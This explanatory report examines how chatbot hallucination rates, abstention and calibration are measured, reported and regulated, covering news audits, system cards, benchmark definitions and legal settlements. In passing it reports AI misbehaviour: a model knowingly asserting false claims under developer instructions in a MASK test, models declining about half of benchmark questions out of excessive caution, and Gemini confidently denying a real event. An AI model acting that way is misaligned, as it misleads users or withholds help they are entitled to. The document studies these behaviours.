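A chatbot may also refuse to answer because its company told it to avoid a sensitive topic, not because it is uncertain. Gemini accounted for 12 of the BBC's 13 early refusals. *How generative AI chatbots responded to questions and fact-checks*, a Reuters Institute test of three chatbots on 100 questions about the 2024 UK election, found that Gemini also often declined to answer. A refusal made under such a policy doesn't show the user whether the model knew the answer. If the company drops the policy, the refusal rate falls, but the chatbot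 gets no better or worse at recognizing gaps in its knowledge.

Medical disclaimers have also become rare. *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (2025) measured how often models' output included one, such as a statement that the model is not a licensed provider. The share of answers to medical questions with a disclaimer fell from 26.3% in 2022 to 0.97% in 2025. For interpretations of mammograms, chest X-rays and skin images, the share fell from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025.

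Those counts cover only warnings inside the answer. The consumer group Which? tested several AI tools and notes that most include a statement somewhere that they make mistakes, so users may still see a general notice on the screen. But that notice may not remind them to see a doctor, which could matter a great deal to someone with a serious symptom. The researchers want disclaimers to be compulsory and to vary with the severity of the case. Such warnings would reflect how much harm an error could do, not how likely it is.

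Tone is harder to measure, but several broadcasters in the 2025 study complained that the chatbots sounded sure of themselves whatever the evidence. One BBC journalist wrote that Gemini should have simply answered "we don't know" but gave an explanation instead. When asked in Finnish why two NASA astronauts had been stuck in space, Gemini denied that this had happened and suggested that the user might be thinking of a science fiction film. The astronauts had spent about nine months on the International Space Station instead of the planned eight days.

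The EBU and BBC list "over-confident tone" as a type of error in a toolkit that accompanies the study, but the journalists did not grade it as a separate criterion, so these examples show that the problem exists but not how common it is. Full Fact's transparency criterion covers uncertainty, along with sources and the separation of fact from opinion. To find out whether users can rely on a chatbot's hedges, graders would need to record whether each answer was hedged and whether it was right. Counting hedges alone would reward a chatbot that adds "I may be wrong" to everything.

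### Why the published rates cannot be ranked

It is tempting to line up the headline figures and conclude that chatbots have improved, or that they know more about elections than about the news. The figures do not measure the same thing:

| Questions | Answers with a problem | What counts | Graders |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBC news, December 2024 | 51% | Any significant issue, including sources and context | 45 BBC journalists |
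| News in 18 countries, May–June 2025 | 45% | Any significant issue, including sources and context | 271 journalists |
| US voting logistics, October 2026 | 13.9% | Outdated or inaccurate information | Dewey Square Group |
| News and policy, before the 2026 midterms | About 30% | At least one verifiable factual error | AI judges |

The last row comes from Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench*, a company's account of its own benchmark. *ChatGPT Is Giving Voters Ludicrous Misinformation Right as the Midterms Hit* (Wilkins, 2026) reports on another check, a review of 3,000 AI-generated voter guides, which found error rates "as high as 48 percent". That figure is a maximum, so it should not be compared directly with averages such as 13.9%.

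The reported problem rate can change several times over depending on which problems are counted. For the same answers in the 2025 news study, the rate is 81% for any issue, 45% for significant issues, and 17% for significant factual errors excluding misquotations. The 13.9% error rate for voting questions falls to 5.9% if only potentially misleading errors are counted.

The choice of questions affects the results by a similar amount. Not counting problems with sources, journalists found significant issues in 9% of the answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup and in 48% of those about whether Donald Trump was starting a trade war. The same chatbots would have a much lower rate of issues in a study with more questions like the first.

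The checks also used different kinds of graders. Journalists may be strict about answers that misuse their own employer's work, and their employers have a stake in the result. Hiding the chatbots' names at least prevents the journalists from favoring one chatbot over another. Forum AI's judges are models that agreed with a consensus of experts 86% of the time. If that figure also applies to factual errors, and every disagreement was in the same direction, the true error rate could be as low as 16% or as high as 44%. The real margin is probably smaller because some mistakes would cancel out.

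Results also depend on which version of a chatbot is tested. A free app, a paid app and an API can run different models under the same name, and some search the web while others answer from training alone. The broadcasters gave the chatbots access to their sites, which many broadcasters normally block, and asked for their own articles as sources, so ordinary users may get different answers. According to NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology*, the user's location, language and earlier conversations can also affect the result, as can system updates. These factors shape the answers users actually get, so public checks that include them are more realistic than laboratory tests that try to hold them constant, but their results are harder to reproduce.

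Comparisons within one check are safer than comparisons between checks, because the questions and graders stay the same. Their results still depend on the criterion, as Gemini's results show, and on the task. ChatGPT came second to last in the Which? test but did much better than Claude and Copilot in the voting test. Perplexity had the highest score in the Which? test and the lowest rate of significant issues in the broadcasters' study.

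For someone deciding whether to use a chatbot, the most useful comparison is with whatever they would use instead. In a 2026 test, NPR and NewsGuard compared chatbots with search engines, using false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. *AI chatbots may be better than search engines* (Huo, 2026) reports that popular chatbots mostly debunked the stories and were less likely than search engines to pass them on uncritically. The AI summaries that appear above search results did worse, and people see those without choosing to ask a chatbot.

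## What developers publish about the reliability of their models

Outside testers can grade only the text a chatbot gives them. Developers can also record token probabilities, repeat a question thousands of times and study the errors users report. They publish some of their findings in launch announcements and in system cards, which describe how they tested a model before release.

In September 2026, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reported that they had searched the documents developers publish about their models for calibration results. The search covered nine model families: OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-OSS, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash and Gemma 3, DeepSeek V3.2, Llama 3, Qwen3 and OLMo 3. The documents contain results on dozens of benchmarks, but none of the documents reports calibration. OpenAI had earlier described how training on human feedback affected GPT-4's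 calibration, but developers did not continue to report calibration in later releases.

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense call their review an illustration and accept that they may have missed isolated cases. The documents they reviewed also differ in age, and Llama 3's report dates from 2024. Most of the benchmarks already mark each answer right or wrong, so to measure calibration a developer would only have to record the model's confidence in each answer as well. The two researchers want every benchmark result to come with a calibration score.

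The pattern also holds in two newer documents, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Each has a section on hallucinations, but neither company compares the model's confidence with its accuracy there. The review looked only for calibration, though, and both cards contain other evidence about wrong answers. Anthropic also counts abstentions, a crude confidence signal with only two levels.

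### The hallucination rate of GPT-6 Astra

For its system card, OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra on ChatGPT conversations in which users had flagged a factual error by an earlier model. It measured how often the new model's response contained any error and how often it repeated the flagged error. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra made substantially fewer errors than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, especially at settings that allow little reasoning. The system card's section on this test shows the results in a chart and does not give the number of conversations.

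OpenAI warns that these error rates are much higher than in ordinary use because the examples are unusually difficult. The selection may also exaggerate the improvement, because earlier models' mistakes determined which conversations went into the test. A new model with the same overall accuracy but different weak points would do better on it than they did.

The figure that drew attention was in the launch announcement, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, which lists results on an "internal hallucination benchmark". Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, a report for the magazine Fortune, used archived copies of the page to follow the changes (times are US Eastern):

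| Version of the announcement | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| 3 September, 2:23 to 3:11 p.m. | 4.2% | 12.2% |
| 3 September, 5:20 p.m. | 2% | 9.4% |
| By the evening of 4 September | 4.2% | 12.2% |

OpenAI told Fortune that most evaluation results vary by a few percentage points, depending on the exact model version, the software around it and the particular run. The company said it had made fixes so that the numbers would be its best estimate of how the available model performs.

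A variation of a few percentage points matters little for a score of 60%, but it can halve a rate of 4.2%. The change also widened the gap with the older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which hallucinated about 2.9 times as often as GPT-6 Astra in the first version and 4.7 times as often in the second. Both rates later returned to exactly their original values, which suggests that OpenAI restored the earlier results instead of rerunning the test. The company gave a specific reason for changing one of its cybersecurity scores, but Forlini reports none for the hallucination rate.

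Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, researchers at Stanford, told Fortune that the system card has "barely any details about the evaluation" and omits the number of test items. Without that number, nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much of the change could be chance. On 240 questions, 4.2% would be about ten errors and 2% about five, a difference that could easily arise between two runs of the same model. On 5,000 questions, the same rates would mean 210 errors and 100, and chance would be very unlikely to explain the difference.

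It is also unclear what counts as a hallucination in this benchmark. OpenAI lists it under "Alignment", and elsewhere in the announcement describes a "capability-hallucination evaluation", which measures the model's misleading claims about its own capabilities, such as saying it has searched the web when it has no search tool. OpenAI writes that GPT-6 Astra is three times less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to misrepresent its capabilities, which is close to the ratio between 12.2% and 4.2%. The 4.2% may therefore have little to do with how accurately the model answers questions about history or medicine.

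Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at Snorkel AI, told Fortune that scores often shift in the final hours before a launch. He would like companies to report what changed when they revise a score. OpenAI does this in GPT-6 Astra's system card, where a dated log records that it corrected the model's health scores on 22 September because a test had been misconfigured.

### How the same model can have a rate of 51%

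On 9 September, less than a week after the launch, the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a hallucination rate of 51% for GPT-6 Astra, down from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In November, it reported a rate of 59% for the newer GPT-6.2 Astra in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). All three models ran at their maximum reasoning effort.

These rates come from AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge in which models answer without searching the web. *AA-Omniscience* (2025), the paper that introduced the test, defines the hallucination rate as the share of incorrect guesses when the model does not know the answer. The firm calculates it by dividing the number of wrong answers by the number of questions the model did not answer correctly, including those it declined to answer.

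Suppose a model faces 100 questions, gets 60 right and 24 wrong, and declines to answer 16. Its 24 wrong answers can produce three different rates:

| Wrong answers as a share of | Calculation | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| All questions | 24 / 100 | 24% |
| Questions it attempted | 24 / 84 | 29% |
| Questions it did not answer correctly | 24 / 40 | 60% |

The first rate is the chance that someone who asks one of these questions gets a wrong answer. The second is the chance that an answer is wrong when the model gives one. The third, the kind that Artificial Analysis publishes, is the chance that the model guesses rather than declines when it cannot give the right answer, which is 60% here.

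A rate of 59% on AA-Omniscience therefore does not mean that 59 of every 100 answers are wrong, because the share of wrong answers also depends on accuracy. If the model answered 60 of 100 questions correctly, about 24 of its responses would be wrong, and if it answered 40 correctly, about 35 would be.

This third rate can rise even as a model gives fewer wrong answers. Suppose a newer version gets 75 questions right and 20 wrong, and declines 5. It makes fewer errors, but its hallucination rate rises from 60% to 80% because it now gives wrong answers to 20 of the 25 questions it doesn't get right. This effect did not occur between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, whose rate fell while its accuracy rose by four points. It might partly explain the rise from 51% to 59%, since GPT-6.2 Astra has the second-highest accuracy of any model on the test. The November article refers to version 1.1 of AA-Omniscience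 and the September one gives no version, so a change to the test could also have contributed.

The phrase "does not know the answer" is also an interpretation. A model that has learned a common misconception gives a wrong answer without guessing, and a lucky guess counts as knowledge. Bang and colleagues define hallucination as inconsistency with the input or the training data, so they would call many of these wrong answers factual errors instead. The *AA-Omniscience* paper explicitly takes a different approach and compares answers with authoritative sources.

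### Two models with equal knowledge

The effect of abstention is visible in real results too. *KGHaluBench* (2026) introduces a test with questions built from a knowledge graph, a structured store of facts. Two small models that are now well behind the leading ones, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, described the subject of the question correctly equally often. The last two rows of this table follow from the first three:

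| | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 38.8% | 38.8% |
| Wrong | 30.0% | 58.7% |
| Declined | 31.2% | 2.5% |
| Wrong, as a share of attempts | 44% | 60% |
| Wrong, as a share of questions not answered correctly | 49% | 96% |

Llama declined far more questions, so it has the lower rate under every definition. The gap between the models is 17 percentage points if we divide by the questions each model attempted, and 47 if we divide by the questions it failed to answer correctly. A company has a reason to choose the second definition if it wants to advertise a large improvement, and to divide by all questions if it wants to report a low rate.

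A low rate may also come from excessive caution. On the same benchmark, GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4 each declined about half the questions. The researchers suggest that when a model declines, it should at least tell users where to find reliable information.

Artificial Analysis also publishes an overall score, the Omniscience Index, which runs from −100 to 100. A correct answer adds a point, a wrong answer subtracts one, and declining to answer has no effect. The model in the invented example would score 60 − 24 = 36. This is the penalty rule that Kalai and colleagues proposed, with a confidence threshold of 50%. That threshold may suit a trivia quiz but is too low for a question about a drug dose.

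Under some researchers' definitions, a correct answer can be a hallucination. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) defines a hallucination as any answer that a model gives when it should have abstained. One of the paper's tests has 100 questions with no supporting document, and the model is supposed to decline all of them, so even a true answer counts as a hallucination. In another test, GPT-4o had a hallucination rate of 0% when the researchers instructed it to abstain without sufficient evidence, but it also declined 10% of the questions it could have answered.

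### Claims, responses and summaries

The tests described so far use questions with one short answer. For longer text, a developer also has to decide whether to score individual claims or whole responses. The news site Aigazine reports both types of score from OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.2, an older model. OpenAI used prompts that resembled real ChatGPT conversations and had an AI model with web access check the responses.

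| Model | Incorrect claims | Responses with at least one major error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Thinking | 1.1% | 7.3% |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 1.5% | 8.8% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 0.8% | 5.8% |

An error rate of 0.8% per claim sounds much better than 5.8% per response, although both describe the same model. If each claim had an independent 0.8% chance of being wrong, a response with seven claims would contain an error about 5.5% of the time, and one with 30 claims about 21% of the time. Many ChatGPT responses contain more than seven claims, so probably either errors cluster in certain responses or some incorrect claims did not count as major errors.

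Apparent progress also depends on whether errors are counted by claim or by response. Between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, the share of incorrect claims fell by 47%, but the share of responses with a major error fell by 34%. Someone who reads a whole answer and acts on it needs the response-level figure. The claim-level figure is more useful for comparing models whose answers differ in length, although padding answers with correct claims can lower it.

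Tests of document summaries use another kind of rate, usually the share of summaries that contain something the document does not support. Suppose a model writes 100 summaries of 20 statements each, and ten of the summaries contain one unsupported statement each. The rate is 10% of summaries but only 0.5% of statements. Neither number measures whether the statements are true, and a model that does very well on such a test can still invent facts when a user asks a question without supplying a text.

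Developers also use "hallucination" for mistakes about the conversation. In an automated audit of Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic counted "input hallucination", which means inventing or misrepresenting the contents of files, the output of tools or the user's earlier messages. The model did this much less often than earlier Claude models. Like OpenAI's possible count of false claims about capabilities, this result matters to users but doesn't measure how often an answer about the world is wrong.

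### Abstention in Anthropic's system card

Anthropic tested its models' knowledge of facts about the world with AA-Omniscience, the same test Artificial Analysis used, but reported the results differently. It ran the public part of the test, which covers 41 topics, and graded each answer as correct, incorrect or an abstention. The main result is a net score, the share of correct answers minus the share of incorrect ones. Claude Mythos 5.1 scored 0.57, higher than every other Claude model except its predecessor, Mythos 5, which scored slightly higher but within the margin of error.

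Anthropic ran all of its hallucination tests on Mythos 5.1, which is available only to approved users. The public version, Claude Fable 5.1, is the same model with more safeguards in areas such as biology and cybersecurity.

A net score cannot show how often a model is wrong. All three of these results would give 0.57:

| Correct | Incorrect | Abstained | Rate as Artificial Analysis defines it |
|---|---|---|---|
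| 57% | 0% | 43% | 0% |
| 70% | 13% | 17% | 43% |
| 78.5% | 21.5% | 0% | 100% |

A user could rely on every answer from the first model, but would get a wrong answer to about one question in five from the third. Anthropic addresses this problem with a chart that separates the three grades. Mythos 5.1 abstained on only about 2% of the questions and got roughly one answer in five wrong, which puts it close to the last row. Its hallucination rate by Artificial Analysis's definition would be around 90%, even though its net score is among the best of any Claude model.

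Anthropic acknowledges that Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than Mythos 5 and so gave both more correct and more incorrect answers. Whether this is an improvement depends on the weight given to a wrong answer relative to a right one. If they count equally, the two models are about even, as the net scores show. If a wrong answer counts three times as much, as in the rule with a 75% threshold, the more cautious Mythos 5 would do better.

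This is more informative than OpenAI's 4.2%, because the test has a name and a published definition, and readers can calculate any of the three rates from the breakdown. Outsiders can also repeat the test because its questions are public, although this means the questions may end up in a model's training data. According to the notes in *Honesty & Hallucinations*, Anthropic used three tests of factual knowledge for an earlier card, including an internal set of difficult questions written by people.

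Neither approach covers everything a user would want to know. Models in the AA-Omniscience test cannot search the web, but many chatbot users get answers based on a search. The breakdown also does not show whether a model's confidence is higher for its correct answers than for its incorrect ones.

Anthropic also tested whether Mythos 5.1 would contradict its own beliefs under pressure, using 904 prompts from a benchmark called MASK. The model did so more often than other recent Claude models. When a developer's instructions called for it, the model wrote that the moon landing was faked or that aliens built the pyramids. Its reasoning showed that it recognized the claims as false but considered them harmless. Better knowledge would not have prevented these statements, and a test with ordinary factual questions would not have revealed them.

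### Written rules on expressing uncertainty

OpenAI and Anthropic also publish documents that describe how their models should behave. OpenAI calls its document the Model Spec, and Anthropic calls its a constitution. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on many examples of how the Model Spec's principles apply.

The 2025 version of the Model Spec ranked five outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. An accuracy score counts the last three the same. A hallucination rate separates wrong answers from no answer, but usually counts hedged and confident wrong answers the same. Neither score would show whether a model follows the full ranking.

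OpenAI reorganized the Model Spec in October 2026 around five values, one of which is honesty and transparency, and removed much of its detailed guidance on style. It wants more capable models to use judgment in cases that explicit instructions don't cover. This approach could work well for expressing uncertainty, because the right amount of hedging depends on the question and on what the user will do with the answer. However, it makes compliance harder to check than a fixed ranking would.

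In its constitution, Anthropic asks Claude to be calibrated, which includes acknowledging when it is uncertain and not conveying more or less confidence than it has. *Honesty & Hallucinations* lists "epistemic non-cowardice" among the company's honesty principles, meaning that the model should not give vague or heavily hedged answers to avoid controversy.

The published tests cover excessive caution better than insufficient caution. Anthropic audited Mythos 5.1 using about 4,100 simulated investigations per model and eight measures of misleading behavior. One measure counts refusals and overly hedged answers on sensitive topics, but none tests whether the model sounds more certain than its accuracy justifies. OpenAI also reports that GPT-6 Astra is less likely than earlier models to add excessive caveats to harmless requests, although those caveats concern safety more than doubt about facts.

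A developer could test for the opposite fault by combining the faithfulness measure of Yona and colleagues with an answer key.

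## Legal cases and official rules on accuracy claims

Developers largely choose which reliability figures to publish, but using a figure to sell a product can break consumer law. In September 2024, Texas Attorney General Ken Paxton announced a settlement with Pieces Technologies over the hallucination rates it advertised. The Dallas company sells AI software that summarizes hospital patients' conditions and treatment for their doctors. At least four major Texas hospitals had been sending it patient data in real time.

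### The hallucination rates of Pieces Technologies

Pieces advertised a "critical hallucination rate" of less than 0.001%, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*. It also advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 per 100,000, which is the same limit.

A buyer would need to know what the company counted. Fierce Healthcare reports that Pieces had generated more than 5.4 million summaries. If the rate refers to summaries, up to 54 could contain a critical hallucination. If it refers to statements, and each summary makes 20, the limit is 1,080. The words "critical" and "severe" also suggest that the rates leave out milder errors, some of which a doctor would still want to know about.

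Such a low rate is hard to verify. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below the advertised one in 100,000 summaries, a reviewer would have to check about 300,000 summaries and find no critical hallucinations. If the rate were exactly one in 100,000, the reviewer would still have a 5% chance of finding none in that many. At one minute per summary, the check would take 5,000 hours.

Texas investigated Pieces under its law against deceptive trade practices and concluded that the company's accuracy claims "were likely inaccurate and may have deceived hospitals", as quoted in The HIPAA Journal's *Texas Attorney General Resolves Investigation of GenAI Healthcare Technology Firm*. The company settled, so no court ruled on the claims.

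Pieces told The HIPAA Journal that it "vigorously denies any wrongdoing" and believes it stated its hallucination rate accurately. It said the agreement concerns only how it reported that rate and does not mention the safety of its products. It also pointed out that the industry has no common system for classifying the risk of hallucinations in summaries of hospital care, so it had used an independently developed one based on severity. Without a common system, it is harder to show that a rate is wrong, and a hospital cannot interpret the rate unless the seller explains its own system.

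The settlement requires that explanation. Whenever Pieces advertises a metric or benchmark, it must clearly and conspicuously disclose what the metric means and how the company calculated it. It must also give customers documentation on several other points:

- the types of data and models it used to train its products
- the intended purpose of the products
- known or reasonably knowable risks and limitations
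- kinds of misuse that could make inaccurate output more likely

The agreement contains no fine but is enforceable. It lasts five years, though the state can end it after one year if Pieces asks. Under Section 17.58 of the Texas Business and Commerce Code, breaking such an agreement is prima facie evidence of a violation, which is enough to prove one unless the company rebuts it.

Texas did not tell Pieces which definition to use. The company can keep counting only critical errors if it says so clearly and the claim is not misleading.

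### The Workado case

In April 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) brought a complaint against Workado, which sold a tool for detecting AI-written text. The case concerned a detector rather than a chatbot's answers, but it involved a similar kind of claim. According to the Federal Register (2025), the US government's official journal, Workado claimed more than 98% accuracy "across all types of text" from programs such as ChatGPT and Claude. The National Law Review quotes the FTC's finding that the tool was just 53% accurate in independent testing on general-purpose content.

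Someone who checked 100 ordinary texts with the detector would have expected about two wrong labels but got about 47, close to the 50 expected from flipping a coin. The FTC alleged that the detector's model could effectively classify only academic writing, although Workado said it had developed the tool on a wide range of material, including blog posts and Wikipedia entries. The 98% figure might have been right for academic texts. A chatbot developer would make the same mistake by advertising a score from school science questions as the accuracy of its medical advice.

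The final order allows Workado to make claims about how well its detectors work only if the claims are not misleading and the company has "competent and reliable evidence" for them when it makes them. Workado must keep that evidence, email eligible customers about the settlement, and report to the FTC after one year and then annually for three more years. In *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model's AI Detection Claims* (2025), the law firm Crowell & Moring observed that the standards for such evidence were still developing and expected them to require information about how a company had trained and tested its model.

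Under their settlements, Workado must have evidence for its accuracy claims, and Pieces must explain how it calculated its figures. Pieces's explanation lets a hospital judge whether a figure is relevant to its own patients, but the published terms do not require Workado to show customers its calculation. Each settlement binds only the company that signed it, although the laws against deception used in both cases also apply to other sellers.

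### Accuracy declarations under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act requires companies to provide accuracy information even if they never advertise a figure, but only for systems it classifies as high-risk. The two main groups are sensitive uses listed in Annex III of the law and AI in products already subject to EU safety rules (Annex I). Examples in the European Commission's *AI Act* overview include software for scoring exams, sorting job applications and assessing credit, and AI components in robot-assisted surgery.

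*Article 15*, on the European Commission's site, requires these systems to have an "appropriate level of accuracy". The provider, usually the company that develops the system, must declare the accuracy level and metrics in the instructions for use. *Article 13*, on the same site, requires those instructions to give the accuracy that the provider has tested and that can be expected in use, along with any known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect it. Where appropriate, they must also describe how the system performs for particular groups of people.

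These instructions are for the deployer, the Act's term for the organization that uses the system. An employer using a recruitment tool, for example, would receive its accuracy figures, but these articles do not require anyone to give those figures to applicants.

Neither article specifies a metric, and the choice can change which system looks better. Suppose 1,000 people apply for a job and 100 of them are suitable:

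| | Suitable applicants accepted | Unsuitable applicants accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool that rejects everyone | 0 of 100 | 0 of 900 | 90% |
| Tool that tries to find suitable people | 80 of 100 | 100 of 900 | 88% |

The first tool has the higher accuracy but is useless to the employer. If providers instead declared the share of suitable applicants found, the figures would be 0% for the first tool and 80% for the second. The Act also sets no minimum for an "appropriate" level. Under Article 15, the Commission is to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods, but the article does not set any.

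These duties do not apply yet. Those for the sensitive uses in Annex III were due to start on 2 August 2026, but less than a month beforehand, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027. The duties for AI in regulated products now start on 2 August 2028.

One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. A company that follows a standard the EU has formally recognized is presumed to comply with the matching part of the Act. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published the first such standard in October 2026, but it covers quality management, and the rest are still in development. If a later standard specifies accuracy metrics, many providers will probably adopt them, since doing so would be the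 easiest way to show that they comply.

Many older systems will be exempt even after the new dates. A provider that puts a system on the market before the rules take effect has to comply only if it later changes the design significantly. The exemption also covers further copies of the same model. Providers of systems intended for public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply. An employer could therefore use a recruitment tool from 2027 for several years without ever receiving an accuracy declaration under the Act.

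### What applies to general chatbots

Whether a system is high-risk depends largely on its intended purpose. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (May 2026) give practical examples of how to classify systems. The law firm Gowling WLG notes that providers must describe a system's intended purpose, including the different uses of a general-purpose system, consistently across all their materials.

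ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini generally fall outside Articles 13 and 15 of the EU AI Act when their developers offer them for everyday questions. A tool that another company builds on one of these models to rank job applicants is likely to be high-risk, and therefore covered by both articles. A developer could also bring its own chatbot under these rules by promoting it for such a use. Further guidance on what high-risk providers must do is still to come, according to Digital Watch's *EU publishes draft guidance on high-risk AI classification under AI Act*.

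General chatbots do have to meet the transparency rules in Article 50 of the EU AI Act. Mills (2026) reports in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* that the duty to tell people they are interacting with AI took effect on 2 August 2026. Providers must also mark AI-generated content, and the European Union gave those with systems already on the market until 2 December 2026 to do so. Like a general disclaimer, these notices and marks do not help users tell right answers from wrong ones.

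Separate rules have applied to the models behind the chatbots since August 2025. Under *Article 53* of the EU AI Act, the developer of a general-purpose model must document how it tested the model and the results, and the EU's AI Office and national authorities can request this documentation. Developers must also provide information to companies that build products on their models. Neither duty requires developers to publish the test results.

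The Act requires more detail about models with "systemic risk", meaning models capable enough to have serious effects across the EU market or on society. *Annex XI* requires their evaluation results, the criteria and metrics used, and the method for identifying their limitations. It does not specify which metrics to use, so a developer could report accuracy and leave out calibration.

A common standard is further away for these models than for high-risk systems. The European Parliament notes that, as of October 2026, the Commission had not yet requested one for these models. The Commission instead refers developers to a code of practice. They can use it to show compliance, but following it does not give them the legal presumption of compliance that a recognized standard would.

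### Official guidance on measurement

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes voluntary guidance on measuring AI systems. Its 2023 AI Risk Management Framework recommends pairing accuracy figures with details of the test method and with clearly defined, realistic test sets that represent the expected conditions of use. An accuracy score measured on academic texts would not meet that recommendation for a detector sold to check blog posts.

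A 2024 supplement on generative AI uses "confabulation" for what most people call hallucination, and defines it as confidently stated content that is erroneous or false. The definition takes into account how confident the answer sounds, which many hallucination rates ignore. A wrong birthday stated as fact would count, but it is less clear whether an equally wrong "I'm only guessing, but perhaps 3 July" would. The supplement recommends measures such as checking the sources and citations in a system's output, but it gives no formula for a hallucination rate.

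NIST addressed language model tests more specifically in 2026. A January draft covers how to choose and run automated benchmarks and how to analyze and report the results. A February report on statistical methods distinguishes a model's accuracy on the questions in a benchmark from its accuracy on the wider range of questions the benchmark is meant to represent.

The difference matters when someone uses a test score to predict performance. Suppose a model answers 160 of 200 questions correctly. Its accuracy on those questions in that run is exactly 80%. If the questions are a random sample of a larger set, the 95% margin of error for the whole set is about 5.5 percentage points. The true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 74% to 86%. A score of 83% for another model would therefore be weak evidence that the other model is better.

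### Whether any rule sets a common metric

The duties and advice differ in whom they bind and who gets to see the information:

| | Whom it binds | Who receives the information |
|---|---|---|
| Texas settlement | Pieces, for up to five years | Customers and readers of its advertising |
| FTC order | Workado | The company must keep its evidence on file |
| AI Act, Articles 13 and 15 | Providers of high-risk systems, from December 2027 or August 2028 | Organizations that use the systems |
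| AI Act, Article 53 and Annex XI | Developers of general-purpose models | Authorities on request; companies that build on the models receive separate documentation |
| NIST guidance | Nobody | Whomever the developer chooses |

None of these rules prescribes a common metric for language model accuracy or a way to show uncertainty to users. Article 13 comes closest to addressing how uncertainty is shown. It requires instructions to include, "where applicable", information that helps the deployer interpret the system's output. For a system that displays confidence scores, that could reasonably include what the scores mean and how well they are calibrated. The deployer might pass this information on to users, but Article 13 does not require it.

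A duty like the one in the Texas settlement would have required OpenAI to explain what it counted as a hallucination and how it calculated its 4.2% hallucination rate, which would have answered much of the criticism of that figure. Companies could still use different denominators if they disclosed them, so the rate would not have been comparable with other companies' rates.

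## Shared categories for comparing reliability

Two reliability figures are comparable only if both testers counted the same things. Using the same test does not guarantee this. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of LLaMA 65B, an older Meta model that scored 63.7 in one report and 48.8 in another on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. The testers used different evaluation harnesses, the software that puts questions to a model and marks its replies.

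The name of a test can also be too vague. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) trace a reported GPT-5 score of 0.994 on "MATH" to the model's accuracy on one part of one version of that test. They collected about 102,000 published results and found 181 cases in which several organizations had reported the same measure for the same model. In 94 of these, the scores differed by more than 5%, though the comparison did not account for chance, which may explain some of the differences. For 98.2% of model-test pairs, only one party had reported a result.

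### What two testers need to record

| Field | What to record | Confusion it removes |
|---|---|---|
| Unit counted | Whole answers or single claims | Taking an error rate per claim for the chance that an answer contains an error |
| Outcome | Number correct, partly correct, wrong and abstained | Taking frequent abstention for better knowledge |
| Error type | The definition used and the number of each type | Comparing invented facts with a count that includes formatting errors |
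| Source of uncertainty | Unclear question, missing knowledge or real variation | Blaming the model for a badly written question |
| Confidence signal | Token probability, agreement among samples or verbalized confidence, with the prompt | Comparing "confidence" figures that measure different things |
| Calibration and discrimination | A score for each | Assuming that well-calibrated confidence can pick out the errors |
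| Model version and tools | Exact version, provider, settings and web access | Treating a free app and a developer's interface as the same product |
| Sample size and margin of error | Number of questions, repeats and groups of related questions | Taking a chance difference for progress |

Testers need to record all of these, but their choices do not always have to match. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from nine countries and the European Union, recommends that testers always score answers the same way. Whether they should also use the same prompt depends on their aim. A company choosing a model for an existing app would test every candidate with the app's prompt, while someone measuring each model's best performance would look for the prompt that suits that model.

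The provider belongs in the record because companies that host the same model may run it with different limits or in a compressed form, which can change its answers. The number of repeats matters because average scores can be equal even when consistency differs. In NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a group of models averaged about 83% on each of two sets of reasoning problems, but their answers to repeated questions were fairly consistent on one set and less so on the other.

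Batzner and colleagues' shared format for such records covers who ran the test, which model they used and how they accessed it, the settings, and what each score means. An optional file holds the individual answers and their marks. If that file included abstentions and stated confidence, anyone could use it to recalculate a hallucination rate with a different denominator or add a calibration score that the original tester left out.

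The format accepts incomplete records because a stricter one would exclude most existing results. Reuel and colleagues found that 96.5% of the results they examined lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test, such as the temperature or maximum answer length. Where developers and outsiders both reported on the same model and test, the developers' reports contained none of these settings.

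### A calibration score beside every result

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense want every benchmark result to be reported with a calibration score. They propose that leaderboards add a column for it and that reviewers treat a missing score as a flaw in the method, comparable to leaving out basic training settings.

Adding a column with only the expected calibration error (ECE) is not enough, because a model that always states its average accuracy as its confidence has an ECE of zero. Adding the AUROC would reveal such a model, as would printing the model's Brier score next to the score it would get by always stating its average accuracy.

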